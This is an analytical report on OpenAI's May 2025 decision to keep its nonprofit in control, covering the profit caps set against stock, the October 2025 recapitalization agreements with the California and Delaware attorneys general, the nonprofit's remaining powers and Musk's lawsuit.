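# OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep its nonprofit in control

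## What OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025, and why it changed its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. It would still turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and remove the caps on investors' profits, but the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

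### The charity of 2015 and the company of 2019

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) in 2015 as a research charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its early years the lab had no products or revenue. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that it raised $137 million in cash from donors, less than a third of it from Musk, as well as computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

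By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost far more than that, around $10 billion, so it created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit, at first a limited partnership and later an LLC. Investors and staff could earn a return up to a cap, and anything left after all the caps were reached belonged to the nonprofit. The new company raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

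The nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity, which ran the LLC, so the nonprofit's board had final authority over the business. Its directors owed their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care, to the mission and not to investors. The LLC's operating agreement also said that the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a 2025 article from the newsletter Obsolete.

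OpenAI told investors when they put their money in that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research, according to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, quotes the 2019 announcement as saying that everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

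In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff backed him, and he returned within days. Investors reportedly liked nonprofit control much less after that.

### The December 2024 plan

In September 2024 the press began reporting that OpenAI wanted a different structure, and on 27 December OpenAI published its plan. It said that investors willing to supply money on the scale it now needed wanted conventional equity, and that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". To fix both problems, OpenAI proposed turning the LLC into a Delaware public benefit corporation, or PBC.

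A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders and stock. Unlike other for-profit companies, it must name a public benefit when it incorporates, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) explained in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, their Associated Press report on the May announcement. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Under Delaware law, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit (8 Del. C. § 362(a)). For OpenAI, the public benefit would be the mission.

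The LLC's operating agreement ranked the mission above profit. The statute requires a PBC's directors to "balance" the mission against shareholders' financial interests but doesn't rank them, so by default the directors weigh them case by case. A PBC that a charity controls is therefore quite different from one that stands alone, and the December plan was for a PBC that stood alone. It would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and run charitable programmes in areas such as health care, education and science. In return for its interest in the LLC, the nonprofit would get shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers.

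The post does not state outright that the nonprofit would lose control. Readers inferred this from the sentence about who would run the business, which is hard to read any other way. Not for Private Gain's *November update* later described the proposal as a typical PBC next to "an entirely separate nonprofit" with no explicit connection to AI safety.

### What Taylor and Altman wrote

*Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), the announcement of 5 May, consists of a short statement by Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, and a longer letter from Altman to employees. Taylor said that the nonprofit would continue to control OpenAI and that the LLC would become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit. He also said that the nonprofit would control the PBC and be a large shareholder in it.

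Altman spent most of his letter arguing for scale. He wrote that people want far more AI than OpenAI can supply, and that meeting that demand takes hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually take trillions. He also wanted the nonprofit to become the largest and most effective in history, and OpenAI to deliver AGI that is safe and beneficial. He wrote only briefly about the structure. PBCs, he said, had become the standard form for rival AGI labs such as Anthropic and xAI, and the profit caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate but no longer did now that there were many. "This is not a sale," he wrote, only a change to a simpler structure.

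Set next to the December post, the new plan differs in one respect.

| | LLC since 2019 | December 2024 plan | Plan of 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit | The PBC itself | The nonprofit |
| Legal form of the business | LLC | PBC | PBC |
| What investors hold | Capped interests | Ordinary stock | Ordinary stock |
| What the nonprofit holds | A capped stake, plus everything above all the caps | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers | Shares, in an amount that independent advisers support |

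The new plan still addressed both of the December complaints. Investors would have conventional stock, and the directors of the business would have a legal duty to take shareholders into account. OpenAI gave up the PBC's independence from the charity, which was a real concession, but perhaps a smaller one than the headlines suggested. SoftBank, the Japanese group that had committed $30 billion and could take back $10 billion of it if the restructuring failed, did not seem troubled. Its finance chief said on an earnings call that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

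Taylor and Altman presented the decision as continuity. Altman wrote that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, was now a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit, and would remain one: "That will not change." This is accurate about the structure, since the December plan never took effect, but it omits that OpenAI had intended for four months to change that structure.

### What they left open

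Three major questions were still unanswered on 5 May: how big the nonprofit's stake would be, what "control" would consist of, and whether Microsoft would agree.

On a call with reporters that day, Taylor declined to give the size of the stake, O'Brien and Beaty reported. He said the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the nonprofit's own board members. That would be an odd sort of check, because the board would be overseeing itself. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their letter to California that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. They added that details remained to be determined.

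Altman's letter named Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's biggest investor for several years, among the parties OpenAI still had to work out the plan with. According to Fast Company's *OpenAI transitions to a public benefit company* (2025), Microsoft would have to approve the new structure and had little reason to refuse. Microsoft did not immediately reply to the Associated Press.

Altman told reporters that it might "maybe be easier" to raise funds as a fully normal company, but that the new structure was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise". He still expected SoftBank's large investment. He added that some investors thought OpenAI was a great business and did not care about its mission, and that he was happy not to have their money.

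### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors for neglecting their duties, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to go to court, so American states give the job to the attorney general. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity".

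California's claim rests on where the charity and its assets are. The *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), which a coalition of Californian nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to Attorney General Rob Bonta on 9 April, makes the fullest argument for it. OpenAI's founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. OpenAI built up that property in California, has its headquarters there, and joined the state's registry of charitable trusts in 2017. The petitioners argue that, under the case law, this gives California authority over the assets even though the charity is incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI's lawyers did not accept all of this, but they chose not to argue about the limits of Bonta's authority while OpenAI was cooperating with both states' attorneys general.

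Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 based on news reports, eleven weeks before OpenAI published its plan. Her office hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, for the review. On 30 December, three days after OpenAI's post, she filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. California was looking into the matter by January 2025, when Bonta's office told The Markup (2025) that it took the protection of charitable assets seriously.

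### The petition, the open letter and Musk

In April 2025 outside groups pressed both offices to act, with differing demands. More than fifty organisations signed the petition, according to Economic Security Project's press release *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), which put the charitable assets at up to $300 billion. The petitioners cited the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became companies and California made them fund independent foundations with the full value of their assets. They asked Bonta to investigate, to sue, and to halt the restructuring until someone had accounted for OpenAI's charitable assets, and then to move those assets to one or more nonprofits with no tie to OpenAI. They did not trust the existing board to protect the assets because, they argued, it had tried and failed to exercise control in November 2023.

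Not for Private Gain sent its open letter to both Bonta and Jennings later in the month. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Their main demand was that the nonprofit keep control of the business. They also wanted the profit caps and other safeguards to stay, and they asked for answers to thirteen questions, including what part investor pressure had played.

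They argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, because OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make AGI go well, and a rich foundation that funds health care and education does not do that. They compared this to a nonprofit for nuclear safety selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also pointed out that investors might well want simpler stock, but OpenAI had never explained why that required the nonprofit to give up control of the business.

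The 5 May decision suggests they were largely right on that last point, since OpenAI kept nonprofit control and still simplified its stock structure. OpenAI met the open letter's main demand but did not agree to keep the profit caps. The petitioners got much less, because the restructuring went ahead and the assets stayed with the board they distrusted.

Musk was a third source of pressure. In February 2025 a consortium he led had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the petitioners took as the minimum the assets were worth. In April Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit. According to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), he declined because Musk had not shown how doing so would benefit the public and seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. In the week before the announcement, a federal judge dismissed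 some of Musk's claims and let others go to trial.

Keeping the nonprofit in control also made the bid somewhat less of a problem for OpenAI. If control did not change hands, nobody had to put a price on it, and OpenAI's lawyers made this argument to Bonta within days. We can only guess whether it influenced the board's decision.

### Whose decision it was

OpenAI and Delaware have described the decision differently. Taylor wrote that "we made the decision" after hearing from civic leaders and after "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. OpenAI's lawyers also described it as a choice the nonprofit's board made after "serious deliberation". When Jennings closed her review in October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business. It wrote that OpenAI had announced the new plan "after engagement and prompting"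 by Jennings and Bonta, and did not mention civic leaders in that sentence.

The two versions are compatible, because a board can decide to do what a regulator has urged, and "prompting" is well short of an order. Each side also had a reason for its emphasis, since OpenAI needed to show that its board made its own decisions and Jennings was announcing the results of a year's work. Neither office took credit at the time. On 5 May California said only that it was reviewing the new plan and that the matter was "ongoing", and Delaware did not immediately answer the Associated Press.

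OpenAI's other stated reason was that it had heard from civic leaders, but this is harder to assess because neither Taylor nor Altman named any. In mid-April OpenAI had appointed a commission to advise on its charitable work, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, and the commission had asked many organisations, including the petitioners, for their views. But on 15 May, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the petition was full of "serious misconceptions" and that its legal positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. They also objected to the petitioners' statement that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That statement was out of date by then, but it had fairly described the published plan when the petitioners made it on 9 April.

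Taylor testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit, but the coverage of his testimony does not settle why the board changed its plan in 2025. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported him as saying that the nonprofit's board still controls the PBC and that the new structure attracts a broader range of investment. Her article gives no reason for the change. DW reported that he also testified about the takeover offer from Musk's consortium. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), that Musk knew of the for-profit plans and sued too late. That argument has no bearing on the board's motives in May 2025.

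The public accounts do not establish which pressure was decisive. They don't show on what terms the two attorneys general would have objected, or what the board would have done without outside pressure. I would give the most weight to the attorneys general, if only because they could go to court on the public's behalf, whereas the petitioners and the signatories of the open letter had to persuade them to do so.

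## What replaced the profit caps, and who gains from it

The financial terms of the 5 May plan matched those of the December plan. Whether replacing the profit caps with ordinary stock was good for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on figures OpenAI has not published.

### How the caps worked

When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it negotiated a maximum return with each investor in advance. It capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment (OpenAI, 2019). In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after that money had returned $1 billion.

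The cap of 100 times applied to first-round investors, though people often describe it as applying to everyone. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, as Fortune (2019) reported, so its cap was separate. By 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public statements about the cap. The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in under four years and grows about sixfold in ten. A stake that started below the cap and grew by 20% a year or less would never reach it.

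The nonprofit had two claims on the company's profits. The first was a capped stake, which it received in 2019 in return for transferring assets to the new company, at a value that OpenAI's lawyers say came from an independent valuation. The second was the residual claim, which entitled it to everything left after all the capped stakes, including its own, had been paid up to their caps.

The nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was worth nothing unless OpenAI became far more than a good business, in which case it was worth a great deal. OpenAI's founders were betting on that level of success, and wrote in 2019 that, if successful, they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff.

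### The October 2025 split

On 28 October 2025, ordinary stock replaced the capped-profit arrangement. Each share now gains equally from any rise in the company's value, with no upper limit. The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. These percentages are financial stakes, and the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors regardless of the size of its own.

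The nonprofit also received a warrant, a contractual right to get more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, the nonprofit gets additional stock, and the higher the price is, the more stock it gets. At ten times the October 2025 share price, the company would be worth about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares in the meantime.

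OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but doesn't give a number of shares or a formula. It says the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success. Microsoft's stake started one percentage point larger, so the nonprofit could become the largest beneficiary and still receive well under half of the gains.

The latest official value of the nonprofit's holdings is $167 billion, as of 31 December 2025. The figure comes from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The holdings consist of $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. That gives the nonprofit more net assets than any other American charity, including Harvard University, though it began 2025 with about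 $14 million on hand.

The nonprofit's holdings are almost certainly worth more now. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in mid-2026. An undiluted 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, but the nonprofit's percentage shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others.

### Caps against stock: an illustration

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Let V be the total the business ever pays to everyone with a claim on it, and let K be the most that everyone other than the nonprofit could receive under the caps. Once all the caps are met, including the one on the nonprofit's own stake, the nonprofit gets V − K. With 26% of the stock instead, it gets 0.26V. The caps are worth more to it when V − K > 0.26V, or when V is greater than K ÷ 0.74, about 1.35K.

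Suppose that K is $1 trillion.

| Total paid out (V) | Nonprofit under the caps (V − K) | Nonprofit with 26% of the stock (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

So the nonprofit does better with stock if OpenAI is a very successful company, but far better with the caps if OpenAI becomes bigger than any company so far. If payouts never reached the caps, the nonprofit's claim on the money above them would have paid nothing, and it would have received only the proceeds of its own capped stake.

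The table leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

- Timing favours stock. The nonprofit has an asset it may be able to sell or borrow against within years, whereas the residual claim might have paid nothing for decades.
- Dilution will push the 26% down as the PBC issues shares. New investors under the old system would have added to K, though, so the caps had a version of the same problem.
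- The warrant helps the nonprofit in the bottom row, but it would have to lift the nonprofit's share from 26% to 80% to close the gap.
- OpenAI has not published the true K. If the caps really did rise by 20% a year, K was growing quickly and the residual claim was receding.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, treated the bottom row as the relevant one. He wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held "the bulk of the profit interests" in a company worth well over $500 billion. That is true if V comes to more than twice K. OpenAI's founders plainly expected this in 2019, but an independent adviser valuing the claim in 2025 would also have had to account for the outcomes in which it paid nothing. "Theft" is a strong word for an exchange that two attorneys general reviewed and allowed, but outsiders can't check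 whether the price was fair without knowing K.

The table also assumes that OpenAI earns the same amount under both systems. OpenAI argues that it would earn more without the caps, because they were keeping money away. For the nonprofit's stock to match the $4 trillion in the bottom row, the business would have to pay out about $15.4 trillion, roughly three times what that row assumes. In the top row, the nonprofit comes out ahead even if the new structure raises no extra money.

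### Altman's reason for removing them

Altman gave a different reason in his letter of 5 May. He said the caps had suited a world in which one AGI effort might dominate, and there were now many. This argument has some merit, because the caps were meant for a company that captured a huge part of the world economy, and competition makes that less likely for any one company.

But if this argument is right and competition keeps profits below the caps, removing the caps gives investors very little. Investors must think there is a fair chance that profits would exceed the caps if they care a lot about removing them, and in that case the public loses the excess. A small chance of an enormous payout can be worth a lot of money today, and the recapitalization moved part of that chance from the nonprofit to the other shareholders.

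Altman's reason works best for the 100-times cap and rather badly for the later ones. An investor with a single-digit cap could reach it if OpenAI did well, even with many rivals, so such caps could put investors off. OpenAI could have offered new investors a higher multiple and kept the nonprofit's residual claim, but its lawyers did not discuss this option when they defended the change to California's attorney general.

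### What investors demanded

In their letter of 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the existing structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined to invest because of this. The investments that OpenAI did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers also noted that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion.

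The complaint about complexity was fair, because it is hard to explain to a pension fund why a rise in OpenAI's valuation appeared as a loss. Before the recapitalization, investors held convertible interest rights, which American accounting rules treat as a liability, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. The liability grew with OpenAI's valuation, producing a charge of roughly $30 billion in the company's 2025 accounts.

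The claim that investors stayed away is weaker. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted to buy more than OpenAI was selling. Some investors may still have stayed away, but the excess demand suggests that in 2024 OpenAI could raise what it asked for, provided it promised to restructure.

The conditions are therefore the better evidence. SoftBank could withhold part of its money if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. That part was reported as $10 billion in May and as $20 billion in Sherwood News' account of the October deal. Either sum is large enough to explain the hurry. But OpenAI had agreed to these terms, so by 2025 its need to restructure was partly self-imposed.

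Microsoft's consent took longer to get. The two companies first reached a non-binding memorandum of understanding. At the same time, Taylor announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (*Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). The final agreement came with the recapitalization. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, and the company kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

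Microsoft also got rid of the risk that OpenAI would end its access just by declaring that it had built AGI, which the previous deal allowed. An independent expert panel must now verify any such declaration, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft will reportedly keep receiving roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirms AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and it has no rights to OpenAI's hardware products.

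Microsoft collects its share of OpenAI's revenue before there is any profit for shareholders to divide, so the nonprofit's 26% stake and Microsoft's 27% stake are less equal than they look.

### Musk's objection, his bid and his lawsuit

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, called the May announcement a "transparent dodge". He said charitable assets would still pass to private persons, no matter who controlled the company.

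OpenAI's lawyers told California that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion, because the nonprofit would keep control of the business. They said the charitable assets were principally the nonprofit's capped and residual stakes in the LLC, and that these had always served charitable purposes. They also cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as another charity with a for-profit subsidiary. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary, so Mozilla has no outside shareholders.

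Buyers normally pay extra for control, and a charity that gives up control has to get a fair price for it, so Musk's $97.4 billion bid gave critics a public figure to compare with any valuation from OpenAI's own advisers. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that, with no change of control, the bid "would have no relevance" even if it had been genuine, and they called it a pretext for disrupting OpenAI's fundraising. Musk's side had said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan.

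The nonprofit kept control and received stock worth more than Musk had offered, though OpenAI's valuation had risen in the meantime. That answers Musk's bid well but Toberoff's charge only partly, because the nonprofit gave up its residual claim in October 2025. The charity lost nothing if the stock and warrant were worth at least as much as that claim, but any shortfall went to the investors and staff whose caps were removed. Keeping control therefore doesn't settle Toberoff's charge, which depends on how the claim, stock and warrant are valued.

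Musk's lawsuit did not settle it either. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder (2026) reported that $134 billion was at stake.

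After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted its finding the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

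The Decoder reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong, or rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. The jury therefore did not find that the two men had stolen the charity, though Musk wrote that the only question was when they had done so. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear how far the appeal has got.

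## Which powers the nonprofit kept and which it lost

The nonprofit still controls OpenAI's business, but the way it does so changed in October 2025. Until then it managed the LLC, so its board could make any decision for the company, such as which model to release, what to charge or whom to employ. The board used this power to fire the chief executive in November 2023.

In a corporation, by contrast, Delaware law puts the directors in charge of the business, and they hire the executives. Shareholders elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on a few fundamental changes such as mergers. A shareholder who dislikes a product can't order the company to withdraw it. If the nonprofit's board wanted to dismiss the PBC's chief executive today and the PBC's directors refused, the nonprofit's board would have to replace those directors first.

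### The letter of 12 May 2025

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Not For Private Gain (2025) told both attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but did not yet protect the mission. OpenAI had published few details, so the group assumed that Delaware law's default rules would apply where details were missing. One of the five signatories, Michael Dorff of UCLA School of Law, had written a book on public benefit corporations.

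The group first pointed out that the PBC's directors, no matter who elected them, would by default owe the balancing duty of any PBC rather than the LLC's duty to put the mission first. It also called the balancing duty "toothless in practice", because only shareholders with significant holdings can sue to enforce a Delaware PBC's public benefit, and the group knew of no reported case in which any had done so.

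In *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court, quoting a legal scholar, described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". If the PBC's board grossly neglected the mission, the nonprofit, as a controlling shareholder, might only be able to fire it.

Reducing the nonprofit's role to choosing directors would also limit the attorneys general. The nonprofit's board managed the LLC, so the attorneys general could use their authority over charities to hold that board to account for anything the LLC did. After the change, they could question only whether the nonprofit had chosen directors well.

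The group argued in a footnote that if the nonprofit fired directors who put profit first, their replacements might have to make the same choice, even knowing that the nonprofit could fire them too. The new directors would face the same circumstances under the same balancing duty.

This probably overstates how much the duty constrains directors. Delaware law protects a PBC director's balancing decision if the director is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve of it. A director would therefore be fairly safe whether they regularly favoured the mission or profit. The nonprofit would depend on choosing directors who favour the mission, and would have no firm rule to hold them to afterwards.

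Not For Private Gain asked for such a rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. The rule would state that directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. To enforce the rule, the paper asked that either the nonprofit get, by contract, at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire directors and executives, or the certificate create other oversight as independent and robust as that of the attorneys general.

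### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, "full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025). In a letter to California on 15 May, the company's lawyers listed the nonprofit's powers to appoint and remove directors and to consent to major decisions. They were replying to the April petition, not to Not For Private Gain.

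The removal power was new information, since Bloomberg had reported just after the May announcement that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit would have it. Granting this power met one of the group's requests. On the directors' duty, however, OpenAI's lawyers confirmed what the critics had assumed. They wrote that PBC directors "must balance three interests", and presented this as an advantage because it made the company accountable to investors and others. They also wrote that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". This is hard to accept, because the nonprofit managed the LLC and would not manage the PBC.

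Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the group's letter, welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had over the LLC, as quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. He added that the job of enforcing the mission would pass from public servants to self-interested shareholders. The nonprofit would be one of the largest shareholders and could sue to enforce the mission, but only if its board wanted to.

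### What the October 2025 agreements settled

*Not For Private Gain* had assumed that default rules would apply, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated several exceptions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists these exceptions, and Delaware imposed matching conditions.

Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's control comes from its Class N stock. As long as the nonprofit holds this stock, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The Class N stock is separate from the nonprofit's 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the PBC's board. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

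Other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the certificate lets shareholders do so by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must vote for it (66.7 ÷ 74). That would be very hard to reach, but the required percentage falls if the nonprofit sells shares or the PBC issues new ones to others.

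Paragraph 7 lists what the PBC can't do without the nonprofit's written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend its stated mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions
- change its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of the Class N stock

These rights protect the structure from change. None of them gives the nonprofit a say over products, prices, budgets or lobbying.

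Paragraph 8 comes closest to what Not For Private Gain had asked for. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI put this rule in the certificate. It removes the balancing duty for these decisions, which also removes the problem of the replacement directors. But the paragraph covers only directors, and Not For Private Gain had also sought the same duty for the officers who run the company from day to day.

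Paragraphs 9 to 11 give the nonprofit a direct role in the same decisions through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. In this area, the nonprofit keeps something like the power it had over the LLC. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every PBC board meeting but may not be a member of that board.

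Under paragraph 13, the PBC must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general cannot veto the plan, but can use that time to study it with experts paid for by the nonprofit (paragraph 20), and can take disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24). The list doesn't mention giving up the Class N stock, though OpenAI would struggle to argue that this was not a change of control.

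OpenAI plans to list its shares on the stock market, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will continue after the listing. The memorandum does not end those powers at a listing, and the PBC could not weaken the Class N rights without the nonprofit's approval.

### The six safeguards

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain listed six safeguards as endangered by the restructuring. Besides those already described, they included OpenAI's promise that AGI, once developed, would belong to the nonprofit to govern, and its Charter commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

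| Safeguard | Before May 2025 | As announced in May 2025 | As agreed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Yes | No by default | Only on safety and security |
| Leaders owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No by default | Yes for the nonprofit's directors; the PBC's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security |
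| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No; the nonprofit has stock and a warrant |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No |
| Commitment to stop competing and assist | Yes | Unknown | Yes, as a published principle |

Paragraph 4 restored the stop-and-assist commitment by requiring the PBC to publish the Charter, which contains it, as the PBC's principles for carrying out the mission. The commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the PBC legally.

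OpenAI did not restore its promise about AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. The PBC can now sell AGI as it sells other products, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety and the choice of directors. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but acknowledged that the old promise would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

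### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose the PBC moves much of its computing power from the free version of ChatGPT to a very expensive service for investment funds. The service is profitable and raises no safety issue, but it serves the mission badly, because OpenAI promised broadly distributed benefits in its Charter.

The PBC's executives and directors decide whether to offer a service. The directors must balance profit, the mission and the interests of the people affected, and a court would very probably accept their decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it. The nonprofit's consent rights don't cover this decision. It can object and appoint new directors, who could cancel the service but would have no duty to. It could also sue as a shareholder, though critics had found no example of such a suit against a Delaware PBC.

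The attorneys general can't use their authority over charities to overrule the decision either. They could argue that the nonprofit's directors breached their own duty to the mission by leaving the PBC's directors in place, but a single bad product would hardly be enough to show that. Under the LLC structure, the nonprofit's board could have cancelled the service.

Suppose the PBC wants to release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The model passes the company's risk thresholds, a rival is about to release a similar one, and a delay would cost billions of dollars.

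The Safety and Security Committee can approve a model release, require more safeguards or halt it. Its members are directors of the nonprofit and owe their duty to the mission. If the decision goes to the board of the public benefit corporation, its directors must also disregard any loss to shareholders.

Commercial reasons could still influence directors' votes indirectly. In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company would be less able to ensure beneficial AGI if it could not compete with better-funded rivals. A director who believes this can vote to release the model on time for the sake of the mission. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the nonprofit's warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, gives the nonprofit its own reason to prefer speed.

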